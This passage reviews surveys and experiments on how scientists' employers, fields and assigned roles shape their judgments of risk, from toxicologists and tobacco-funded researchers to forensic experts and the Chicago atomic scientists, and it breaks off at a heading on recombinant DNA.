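Toxicologists are the best group for checking whether scientists' judgments of risk vary with their employer, because they have similar training but work for companies, universities and government agencies. In 1992 Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic published a survey of members of the US Society of Toxicology. According to a shorter account by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, in *Intuitive Toxicology*, 170 toxicologists completed it.

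One statement in the survey bears directly on risk: if a study produces evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure that the chemical will cause cancer in humans. Regulators rely heavily on animal tests, so a toxicologist who rejects this statement will see less danger in many of the chemicals that fail those tests.

Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the survey in two other countries. *Intuitive Toxicology II* reports a 1993 survey sent to all 490 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology, of whom 150 (31%) replied. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996) reports a 1994 survey sent to all 857 members of the British Toxicology Society, of whom 312 (36%) replied. The table shows the share of each group that agreed with the statement about cancer.

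| Country | Industry | Universities | Government | Gap between industry and universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | 48.9% | 52.7% | 26.9 points |
| Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% | 16.2 points |
| Britain | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% | 9.6 points |

The gap is in the same direction in all three countries, and government toxicologists also agreed more often than those in industry. But only the American gap is clearly too large to be due to chance. If the 170 Americans were split about evenly among the three kinds of employer, the margin of error on their gap would be about 17 points. The Canadian groups had at most 60 members each, so the margin there was at least 18 points. In Britain, about 116 industry toxicologists and 82 academics replied, which gives a margin of about 13 points.

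A rough average of the three surveys, weighted toward the more precise ones, gives a gap of 16 points, give or take 9. So the affiliation effect on this question is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The British paper's discussion overstates the result in describing industry toxicologists as "much more likely than others" to reject the statement, since the British figures alone don't establish any difference.

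The surveys covered different countries, and the drop from 27 points to 10 could be due to chance, so the three gaps don't establish a trend towards agreement. Country mattered about as much as employer. Canadian toxicologists in industry were slightly more likely to accept the statement than British academics.

*Intuitive toxicology in the 21st century* (Bearth, Roth and colleagues, 2024) returned to the subject three decades later with surveys of the Swiss public and European risk assessors, which asked about tests on animals, on cells and by computer. Because it compared the public with the assessors, it can't show whether assessors in industry still differ from those elsewhere, and this remains unknown.

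### Doubts that appear when a test finds cancer

Toxicologists in industry did not especially object to the surveys' more general statement that animals' reactions to a chemical reliably predict human reactions. In Britain, 51.7% of them agreed with it, compared with 36.9% of academics, and in Canada the two groups were within four points of each other. Neil and colleagues found the same pattern in the United States, where industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than the others in animal tests generally, but less confident once a test had found cancer.

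When the statement changed from animal reactions in general to evidence of cancer, agreement fell by 22 points among British industry toxicologists but rose by 2 among British academics. In Canada, it fell by 26 points in industry and 13 in universities. This pattern is better evidence of motivated belief than the gap in the table. A general distrust of animal tests would apply whatever the tests found, but doubting them more when they find cancer is convenient for a company that sells chemicals.

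The same pattern also has a plausible scientific explanation. Laboratories give animals very large doses, which can damage tissue and cause tumours that smaller doses would not. In the British survey, 85.5% of all respondents agreed that animal studies overestimate the cancer risk to humans for reasons like this. A toxicologist could therefore think that rats are a good guide to most reactions but a poor guide to cancer. Government toxicologists had no product to sell, and their agreement also fell, by 15 points in Britain and 12 in Canada. Motivated belief may explain why agreement fell further in industry, but it can't explain the whole fall.

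Better information doesn't seem to account for the rest. British industry toxicologists had more experience of testing than academics did, so they might have learned how unreliable the tests are. But when the survey asked everyone to judge the results of four real animal studies of an unnamed chemical, those who often worked with animals tended to see stronger evidence of cancer, as did those with more years of experimental work. These correlations were weak (0.16 and 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match), but if experience had taught toxicologists to distrust the tests, they should have been negative.

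Men and women also answered differently, and women made up 38% of the academics but only 23% of the industry toxicologists. British women rated 27 of 29 hazards as more dangerous than men did, and were more likely to accept the statement about cancer. The difference in the share of women can explain only a little of the gap between employers, because it would have produced a gap of less than 4 percentage points even if women had been 25 points more likely than men to accept the statement.

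The British toxicologists' answers about particular hazards are harder to explain only by a wish to defend their employers' products. Academics were at least 15 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in six of the 29 hazards. Three of these were prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs and chemical pollution in the workplace, where a company might have something to defend. The others were alcohol, suntanning and nuclear reactors. Few toxicologists have an employer with a stake in suntanning, so industry may have attracted people who worry less about risks of every kind.

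Toxicologists with the same kind of employer still disagreed widely. A US government panel had classified the evidence in each of the four animal studies, and only eight of the 312 British respondents matched the panel on all four. Where a toxicologist works therefore only weakly predicts how they will judge a chemical.

### Scientists with tobacco industry grants

Industry money had much less visible effect where the evidence was overwhelming. *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards* (Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues, 1991) surveyed scientists with grants from the Council for Tobacco Research, the cigarette companies' joint committee. The vast majority believed that smoking was addictive and caused a wide range of serious diseases. According to Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes*, 93% strongly believed that smoking caused most deaths from lung cancer.

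The council was then spending $18 million a year on research, while the industry still denied that anyone had proved smoking harmful. In response to the poll, the industry said it sponsored studies regardless of their results. But Cummings and his colleagues concluded that the companies would not accept the opinions of even the scientists they had chosen to fund.

These scientists received grants but weren't company staff. They could lose a grant and keep their jobs, and most presumably needed the respect of colleagues who accepted the evidence. A chemist at a cigarette company was in a different position, so the survey is weak evidence of what company employees believed in 1991. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether scientists without tobacco money would have answered differently, though with 93% agreement among those surveyed, they could not have agreed much more often.

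The contrast with the toxicologists is consistent with motivated belief. Twenty-seven years after the Surgeon General's report, a scientist had to ignore a great deal of evidence to doubt that smoking caused lung cancer. The relevance of a rat's tumour to human health was still a matter of opinion, so an employer's interest could more easily influence a scientist's answer. Neil and colleagues similarly called the affiliation effect "a natural outgrowth of the scientific ambiguity".

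### Nuclear waste

Most surveys compare scientists by either employer or field. *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared them by both, using replies from 1,011 American scientists and engineers.

Life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also saw more environmental risk overall, preferred stricter environmental rules and more strongly opposed imposing risks on people who had not consented. Independently of field, scientists who worked at universities or in state or local government saw more risk from nuclear energy and waste than those who worked for federal organisations, for private research laboratories or as business consultants.

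The federal government made and stored nuclear weapons waste, so its scientists were closer to being insiders than state government scientists were. This result is therefore a second sign of an affiliation effect, in a different industry. But many of the federal scientists may have had nothing to do with nuclear materials, and the comparison doesn't separate those who did.

*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991) seems to describe the survey that produced these replies, because the two groups of scientists in it also add up to 1,011. They were Colorado and New Mexico members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a general scientific society. The response rates were 67% and 75%, about twice those of the toxicology surveys, so non-response is less likely to have skewed the results. But both states had large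 federal nuclear facilities and years of disputes over nuclear waste, so scientists there may have had firmer opinions than scientists elsewhere.

Sandia National Laboratories, which worked for the US Department of Energy and had an interest in how people saw nuclear waste, paid for the 1991 survey. The researchers were at the University of New Mexico and stated that the conclusions were their own. They found that federal scientists saw less risk than academics did, a result that did not obviously make a federal laboratory look good.

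Political outlook is another possible explanation for such differences. In *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* (1987), Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter argued that opposition to nuclear power among American elites often reflected broader criticism of American institutions. They found that scientists, and energy specialists in particular, supported nuclear power more than many other groups did. But people who know a lot about nuclear energy often work in it, so the specialists' support could come from their knowledge, their jobs or both. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that political ideology was an important predictor of how state legislators saw the risks of nuclear waste, but not of how scientists saw them. If that is right, ideology probably doesn't explain the differences between scientists with different employers in their sample.

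### Geologists and climate change

Exxon's climate modellers agreed with outside experts, but they were a small part of a company full of engineers and geologists. Two surveys give some idea of what people in those professions thought about climate change, although neither sampled an oil company's staff.

For *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009), Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman sent a short online survey to 10,257 Earth scientists, and 3,146 (31%) responded. Of the respondents, 82% said human activity was a significant contributing factor in changing global temperatures. Among 77 climatologists who published mainly on climate change, 97% agreed. Economic geologists, who study deposits such as metal ores and fuels, were the least likely to agree, with 47% of 103 doing so.

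Doran and Zimmerman drew their sample from universities and government research organisations, so that last figure doesn't measure what oil and mining companies' geologists believed. The economic geologists mostly had the same kinds of employer as the climatologists, so the 50-point gap is mainly a difference between fields. The economic geologists may still have had consulting work, research grants or former students in industry, which would give them a stake that their employer's name doesn't show. They also knew less about the climate than the climatologists did.

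In *Science or Science Fiction?* (2012), Lianne Lefsrud and Renate Meyer analysed answers from 1,077 members of the professional association for engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, the centre of Canada's oil industry. Nearly all (99%) thought the climate was changing. About 26% attributed the change mainly to humans, 27% mainly to nature and 45% to both.

These respondents were far more sceptical than climate scientists and, on this question, than Exxon's own modellers had been in 1982. This suggests that the internal Exxon papers, which climate specialists wrote, are a poor guide to what the company's other technical staff believed. The survey doesn't show that oil companies made their employees sceptical, because most respondents were not climate researchers, many probably lived in communities that depended on oil, and there was no matching group of engineers from somewhere without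 an oil industry.

### Virologists and epidemiologists

The gain-of-function dispute seemed to divide virologists from epidemiologists. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, published an anonymous survey of experts, *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024). Of the 1,138 experts invited, 168 from 47 countries gave usable answers (15%), including 74 virologists and 78 epidemiologists.

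In the survey, 96% of virologists and 85% of epidemiologists said the next pandemic would most likely have a natural origin. The difference is probably not due to chance, but it depends on very few people, since only about 3 virologists and 12 epidemiologists expected something else.

The survey also asked for numerical probabilities. Medical Brief, summarising an article in the journal Science, reports that virologists gave an average probability of 8% that a laboratory accident will cause the next pandemic, and epidemiologists 21%. These second-hand figures need some caution because the same two numbers appear in the survey's main report with different meanings. In that report, 8% is the share of all experts who thought an accident the most likely cause of the next pandemic, and 21% is the average probability they gave to an accident as the cause of Covid-19. The direction of the reported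 gap still agrees with the 96% and 85%.

If natural pandemics occur about every 30 years, as Fouchier wrote, a probability of 8% implies roughly one accidental pandemic every 350 years, and 21% implies one every 110 years. These figures cover all kinds of research in every laboratory, so they don't contradict Fouchier's estimate of less than one in 33 billion years for his own work. But they suggest that virologists as a group don't consider laboratory accidents a negligible danger, and that their estimates are much closer to those of epidemiologists than Fouchier's was to Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

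On the origin of Covid-19, Ackerman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two fields. Virologists gave a natural origin an average probability of 82% and epidemiologists gave it 72%. This gap is about the same size as the gap on the question about the future, although the results have given the impression that the fields agree about the past and disagree about the future. Individual answers varied so much that the survey was too small to detect a 10-point difference reliably, so the lack of a significant difference is not evidence that the fields agree.

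Virologists have a collective reason to favour natural origins, since proof of a laboratory accident would damage their field and probably bring new restrictions. Few of those surveyed can have worked on gain-of-function experiments, because only about a dozen laboratories do them. The survey therefore measures the effect of training and loyalty to a field, which looks modest, rather than the effect of a personal stake in the experiments.

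Medical Brief describes two other weaknesses. A third of respondents claimed to know a paper that the survey team had invented as a check, and only 22% knew of an important 2018 research proposal involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The team also let invited experts recommend others, which could have brought in groups of like-minded people. Seth Baum, one of the survey's authors, replied that familiarity with the literature did not correlate significantly with views on the origin. The survey's main strength is its anonymity, which gave virologists little reason to defend their field in public.

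### How large the differences are

Percentage gaps can mislead when the starting points differ. A drop in agreement from 96% to 85% nearly quadruples the share who don't agree, while an equal drop from 55% to 44% raises it by about a quarter. Odds ratios account for this difference. The odds of agreement are the share who agree divided by the share who don't, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. A ratio of 1 means the two groups agree at the same rate.

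| Comparison | Type of difference | Shares | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US toxicologists: universities and industry | Employer | 49% and 22% | 3.4 |
| Canadian toxicologists: universities and industry | Employer | 58% and 42% | 1.9 |
| British toxicologists: universities and industry | Employer | 39% and 30% | 1.5 |
| Next pandemic: virologists and epidemiologists | Field | 96% and 85% | 4 |
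| Climate change: all Earth scientists and economic geologists | Field | 82% and 47% | 5 |

The differences between fields are larger than those between employers, but the comparison is rough. Each survey asked a different question, and the ratio for virologists could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 16. People in different fields also know different things, whereas toxicologists at different employers all know something about animal tests. We would expect climatologists and economic geologists to disagree about the climate even if nobody had a stake in the answer.

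A fairer comparison would measure both differences by asking the same group of scientists the same question. Barke and Jenkins-Smith come closest to this, and found that field and employer were each statistically significantly associated with perceived risk. Statistical significance doesn't show which association was larger. In a sample of 1,011 split into two equal groups, a gap of about 6 percentage points would be significant.

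In Canada, 82% of the public agreed with the statement about animal cancer tests, compared with 51% of toxicologists. This 31-point gap is about twice the Canadian gap between university and industry scientists. The employer's effect is large enough to matter when a committee is closely divided, but too small to split university and industry scientists into opposing camps.

### Why one survey can't separate selection from influence

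Suppose 200 newly qualified toxicologists take jobs, half in industry and half in universities. If 71 of them accept the statement about cancer, and 49 of those 71 choose universities, a survey will show 49% agreement in universities and 22% in industry. It will show the same percentages if 98 accept the statement, 49 in each place, and 27 of those in industry later stop believing it. The job has changed people's views only in the second case.

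The American figures fit both explanations equally well. Slovic and colleagues warned in the Canadian paper that scientists with different employers also differed in other aspects of their experience, and that identifying the causes would take research designed for the purpose. Adjusting for sex or years of experience would account for some of these differences, but not for the attitudes that led people to choose one employer over another.

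Comparing new employees with veterans would reveal only a little about whether the job changes how scientists judge risk. If the veterans in a company see less danger than the newcomers, the job may have changed their views, or those who saw more danger may have left. Older scientists may also have learned different things as students. Researchers would need to survey the same people before their first job and again several years later, and to track those who moved between industry and universities.

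The same problem affects any survey that questions people only once, including those of AI researchers. Experiments that assign roles at random avoid it.

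## Experiments on how pay and role change judgment

Experiments that assign roles at random can show whether a role changes what people believe, which the surveys of toxicologists cannot. In such experiments with litigants, company valuers and debaters, people came to believe what suited their assigned side. The effect was large in some short laboratory tasks and smaller among experienced debaters.

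### Predicting a judge's award

In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein ran a series of experiments based on one lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Participants were randomly assigned the role of plaintiff or defendant, and all read the same 27 pages of evidence. They then predicted how much a judge had awarded after reading those pages. They earned money or points towards a grade for accurate predictions, so they gained nothing by exaggerating.

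Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, ran this task with 98 business students, who then tried to negotiate a settlement. In 26 pairs, the plaintiffs predicted awards about $21,800 higher on average than the defendants did, a gap of about 70% of the real award of $30,560.

The other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their gap was about $4,700, and 4% of them failed to settle, compared with 35% of the pairs that hadn't made a list. The researchers concluded that the exercise had removed the bias, but with so few pairs, the remaining gap could have been as large as $17,000. In an earlier experiment, telling people about the bias had made no difference, because they expected their opponent to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

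In a 1995 version of the experiment, the researchers varied when people learned which side they were on. The gap between the two sides' predictions was about $25,000 wider when people knew their side before reading the evidence than when they learned it afterwards. Both groups had the same stake in the outcome by the time they made their predictions, so the difference must have arisen while they were reading. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, therefore attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. Company scientists are in the position of the more biased group, since they usually know who employs them before they see the data.

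Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles first, but the effect was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis comparing the original effect with no effect mostly favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still called the replication successful, which seems generous because only the direction of the effect held up.

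### Valuing a company for someone else

Babcock's participants were parties to the dispute, whereas a company scientist is more like a hired adviser. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and one agent for each side. All four read the same information about a company. The agents advised their clients, then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. The agents earned an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors.

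The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. When the researchers asked the agents how much their roles had shifted their valuations, the answers accounted for only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap. This fits the theory in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) that professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

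Some agents received a flat fee, some were paid according to how well their client did, and some could hope for more business from the client. The form of payment made no significant difference, and the researchers concluded that accountability to a client mattered more than money. But with only about nine agents for each combination of side and payment, the margin of error when comparing two payment schemes was about $8 million. That is as large as the whole gap between the two sides, so the experiment can't show that pay is unimportant. Incentive pay isn't necessary for a gap, though, because the two sides' private valuations still differed by $5.2 million in a further experiment where every agent received a flat fee.

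Moore and colleagues also tested 139 auditors from one of the four biggest American accounting firms. The auditors judged five hypothetical sets of accounts for which the rules gave no clear answer. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved 29%, and those who imagined working for an outside investor approved 21%. The margin of error on this difference is about 7.5 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. These auditors also had reason to be careful, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice.

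Courts ask forensic psychologists to judge how dangerous an offender is. According to *More Than a Feelin'*, a legal article on settlement decisions, psychologists who think the prosecution hired them give defendants higher risk scores than those who think the defence did, even when the facts are the same. In the best-known experiment, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues misled 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists about which side was paying them. The two groups' scores differed by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. But the experts were scoring offenders for a supposed client and gave no separate private estimate, so some may have knowingly adjusted their scores to suit that client.

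### Debaters who argue an assigned side

Debating tournaments assign sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) used this in *Self-Persuasion* to study experienced people who badly wanted to win. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The debaters learned the motion and their side, then prepared for 15 minutes. Before anyone spoke, they privately estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true. For a motion on free movement in the European Union, for example, one statement was about the results of an opinion poll in Britain.

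Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups' beliefs were the same. After 15 minutes of preparation they were 7 percentage points apart, with each side more inclined to believe the facts that helped its case. They were also 6 points apart on which side would win the same debate in other rooms, which didn't depend on their own skill. After an hour of hearing the opposing arguments, the factual gap was still 5 points, and about four-fifths of that gap remained the next day.

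The researchers rewarded accuracy with a chance of winning a prize:

chance of winning = 1 − (R − r)²

Here r is the probability the debater stated, and R is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. A debater who thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true has the best chance of winning the prize, 76%, by saying 60%. Saying 70% would lower that chance to 75%.

Raising the prize from €5 to €50 did not reduce the factual gap, which Schwardmann and colleagues take as a sign that the effect is robust. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the formula barely reduces the payout for small exaggerations. With a €50 prize, a debater who shifted an honest answer by 3.5 points, half the gap, would have lost about 6 cents on average. Better evidence that the beliefs were sincere is that the debaters had no obvious reason to exaggerate in a private answer, and that the gap was still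 there a day later, after they had argued about other things.

The factual gap was smaller among more experienced debaters. It was 4 points for those with more than the median years of debating, compared with 10 points for the rest. But both groups were about equally overconfident about their side's chances in other rooms.

The table puts the experiments on a common scale. The figure for the judge's award is the effect of knowing one's side before reading the evidence. Each of the other figures is the difference between the two roles.

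| Participants | What they judged | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory participants, 1995 | Judge's award | 0.93 |
| Laboratory participants, 2019 replication | Judge's award | 0.39 |
| Volunteers with varied pay | Value of a company | 1.2 |
| Volunteers with a flat fee | Value of a company | 1.0 |
| Working auditors | Whether accounts followed the rules | 0.4 |
| Debaters | Factual statements | 0.26 |
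| Debaters | Which side would win elsewhere | 0.23 |

Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that the effects in their study, including a weak one on charitable donations, averaged about a fifth the size of those in earlier laboratory studies. To explain the difference, they suggest that journals may have favoured striking results and that laboratory researchers may have chosen unusually divisive topics. Hippel and Hoeppner's study was the only exact replication they knew of among the earlier studies they reviewed. The debaters' figures are probably the most reliable, because the sample was large and the researchers registered their plans in advance.

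### How securitisation managers bought their own homes

Experiments can show that a role changes people's sincere beliefs, but not whether a particular group of insiders was sincere. There is sometimes evidence of that in how the insiders handled their own money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, securitisation managers turned mortgages into investments that depended on homeowners' payments. When house prices collapsed, a popular explanation was that these managers had seen the danger and ignored it because their pay rewarded them for it.

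In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested whether mid-level securitisation managers privately expected a crash by examining their own home purchases and sales in 2004–2006. A manager who expected one had good reason to sell, or at least to put off buying a bigger house, whatever he told investors. The average manager did neither, and some groups were especially aggressive in increasing their exposure to housing. In a preliminary version from 2012, Cheng and colleagues also reported that real estate lawyers, who knew the market but worked outside securitisation, did better with their own homes than the managers.

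This is good evidence against concealment, at least for the average manager. People do buy homes for family reasons, but that is equally true of the uninformed groups the researchers compared the managers with. A few managers may still have known better. Others may have known that particular loans were bad but expected house prices overall to keep rising. They could then have deceived investors about the loans while sincerely misjudging the market.

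The study also can't show that the job made managers optimistic, because optimists may have been more likely to choose it. But it separates sincere error from concealment without relying on the insiders' own words, which is rare. The closest equivalent for tobacco would be a record of whether the chemists who found carcinogens in smoke quit smoking, though addiction would make that hard to interpret.

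### Funding and published conclusions

Industry money appears to have a much larger effect on what scientists publish. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews for *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). Authors with links to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of them, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). After adjusting for review quality and other differences, they found that the odds of this conclusion were 88 times as high for authors with industry links. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16 to 477, but even 16 is far above the odds ratio of 3.4 between American toxicologists in universities and industry.

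The effect is smaller in medical research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For findings about harm, the ratio was 1.37, but the plausible range was 0.64 to 2.93, so the review doesn't show whether sponsorship changes how much harm researchers report.

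These results measure published output, which can differ even if researchers' beliefs don't. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak rival, or publish only the trials that went well. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies did about as well as others on standard checks of method, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, so sloppy experiments don't seem to explain the difference. They also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with the studies' own results, which suggests that some of the bias is in how the conclusions are worded.

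The tobacco companies could also choose whom to pay. If they picked scientists who already doubted that passive smoking was harmful, the odds ratio could be 88 even if the money changed no one's mind. Barnes and Bero's result is a strong reason to distrust an industry-funded review, but we can't tell from it whether the review's author believed what they wrote.

### From short tasks to scientific careers

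None of these experiments involved scientists judging the dangers of their own research. The effect could be stronger over a career, because a company scientist may have the same side for decades, while debaters get a new one every round. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debates reduced disagreement between left- and right-leaning debaters but not between assigned sides. They suggest that disagreement persists when people have to keep arguing for their side, which many jobs require. The effect could also be weaker, because scientists have data and colleagues to correct them, and experience did reduce the debaters' bias about facts.

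The experiments also gave people a side to represent, whereas a company usually asks a research scientist to find something out. Exxon's climate modellers had no side to argue, and in their clearest errors they overestimated the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. Fouchier was more like a debater when he calculated his laboratory's risk in answer to critics. So the experiments are probably a better guide to how insiders judge risk when they are defending their work than when they are just doing it.

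Small biases can also compound in a risk calculation. In Moore and colleagues' first valuation experiment, the average valuation by sellers' agents was about 1.8 times the average by buyers' agents. If two opponents differed by that factor on each of the eight adjustments in Fouchier's calculation, always in the direction that suited them, their final estimates would differ about a hundredfold. A gap that size could easily change a decision about whether to allow an experiment, but it is far smaller than the factor of 40 million that separated Fouchier's estimate from his critics'.

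## Scientists who warned about their own field

In the experiments, people came to believe what suited the side they represented. But some scientists have warned about their employer's product or their own line of research. At least twice, in disputes over radiation and genetic engineering, they thought the danger was greater than the evidence at the time could establish. So insiders don't always play down risk, though it is much harder to tell from such warnings how many of their colleagues agreed.

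### The Chicago scientists in 1945

On 1 June 1945 a committee advising the US government recommended using the atomic bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory then formed a group to study the question, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). On 11 June, in *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) urged the government to consider demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island first. They feared that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control and start an arms race.

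The Franck Report warned about how governments would use the bomb, not about technical failure. It didn't dispute the Los Alamos designers' predictions, but it made some of its own. It said other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, with help from spies, whereas General Groves had thought it might take 20 years. Although the scientists were trying to alarm the government, they underestimated the bomb's power. They expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years, but the Trinity test produced about that much five weeks later.

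Military censors blacked out part of the report. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and advisers including Oppenheimer found its recommendations unpersuasive, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011).

Leo Szilard, a physicist in Franck's group, also petitioned the president. His first version, reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked the president to rule out atomic attacks in the present phase of the war. It got 59 signatures, but Szilard never submitted it. He wrote a milder version to attract more support, and 70 people signed it, including Szilard himself. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked that the country not use the bomb unless it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. According to Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, Groves delayed the petition until the bombs were ready. Government files contain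 later lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the dates their jobs ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, suspects that officials used the lists to retaliate.

That July, Arthur Compton had Farrington Daniels, the Chicago laboratory's director, poll the scientists in secret. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) gives the results.

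| What the United States should do | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring a prompt surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
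| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but don't use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Ptak (2008) remarks that people could find support for almost any position in these numbers. The first three options all allowed military use, so 87% accepted it at least as a last resort. Mitchell counts the middle three and reports that over 80% wanted a demonstration. The most popular option is the most ambiguous, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over empty land or an attack on a military base. The poll was about what the government should do, so it doesn't show how likely the voters thought an arms race was.

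Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, worked on the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one. He quit in late 1944 when he learned that the Germans had given up. He later recalled that officials let him go on condition that he didn't tell his colleagues why, so they didn't learn of his doubts when he left. In 1955, from outside the weapons program, he used Japanese measurements to calculate that much of Castle Bravo's energy had come from splitting uranium, which made its fallout far dirtier than officials had admitted.

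### Gofman and Tamplin on permitted radiation

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin studied the health effects of radiation at the Livermore weapons laboratory. They didn't start out as opponents of nuclear technology. In 1957 Gofman said publicly that nobody had proved any harm from nuclear testing. In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout had killed about 400,000 infants, and Tamplin calculated that the number was at most about 4,000.

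That October they argued that the radiation limit for the public, 0.17 rad a year, was at least ten times too high. Calabrese reconstructs their arithmetic in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*. Someone who received the limit every year would accumulate about 5 rad by age 30. They assumed that each rad raised the cancer rate by 1%, so 5 rad would raise it by 5%. Americans got about 280 cancers a year per 100,000 people, so a 5% increase meant 14 extra cases per 100,000, or 14,000 a year among 100 million adults. They added 2,000 because young children are more sensitive, and soon doubled the total to 32,000 by assuming that each rad did twice as much harm. Gofman later told Mother Earth News that they had found the risk was 20 times the official estimates.

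The Atomic Energy Commission replied that Gofman and Tamplin had no new data, that small doses spread over years probably did less harm than large sudden ones, and that the whole population could never receive the maximum dose, because the limit applied at the boundary of a power plant. According to a history on the website of the NRC, the agency that now regulates American nuclear power, the commissioners decided to let other scientists criticise the two men and not to restrict what they did. But Roger Batzel, an associate director at Livermore, pressed Tamplin to change a paper that called for a halt to building reactors. Twenty-nine radiation experts, most of them at universities and national laboratories, complained to Congress that a "tiny minority" was alarming the public. Gofman called one critic an idiot and said there was "not a shred of honesty" in the Commission's officials.

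By 1972 the Commission had cut the funding for 12 of Tamplin's 13 staff, according to The Nation's *John Gofman’s Nuclear Courage*. In an interview for the US Department of Energy's *Oral Histories*, Gofman said that the Commission also forced Livermore to end his $250,000 a year in research funding. He returned to his professorship at Berkeley. He acknowledged that the Commission's inspector general had found no evidence of harassment, but losing nearly all their staff would discourage most people from speaking up.

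The Commission's own regulatory staff were proposing to cut the limits by more than Gofman and Tamplin proposed. The colleagues who wrote the rebuttal apparently didn't know this. The commissioners approved the staff's proposal, but the congressional committee that oversaw them blocked it.

Robert Finch, the health secretary, thought Gofman and Tamplin had overestimated the risk, but he recommended a review of the limits. In a letter that Surgeon General Steinfeld (1970) forwarded to the council responsible for the limits, Finch wrote that official expert groups used a similar method but believed it probably exaggerated the danger. The National Academy of Sciences carried out the review, and in 1972 its committee estimated that exposing everyone to the limit would cause 3,000 to 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. Since about half of cancer patients then died of the disease,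 this is close to Gofman and Tamplin's first figure and well below their second.

Calabrese notes that about a decade later, official estimates had fallen to roughly a tenth of Gofman and Tamplin's. But in 2006 another Academy committee estimated that a dose of 10 rad would cause cancer in about one person in 100. At that rate, 200 million people receiving 0.17 rad a year would develop about 34,000 extra cancers a year, close to the 32,000 that many experts had dismissed.

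That calculation assumes that even the smallest dose carries a proportionate risk, which Calabrese has long disputed. President Trump's executive orders on nuclear power have reopened the argument, according to *Nuclear Power Reforms*. The Commission was right that the public would never receive the doses used in the calculation, and Gofman and Tamplin had themselves said that actual exposure was far lower. Gofman and Tamplin therefore seem to have been roughly right about the danger of each rad, but their headline number was based on a level of exposure that never occurred.

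### Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

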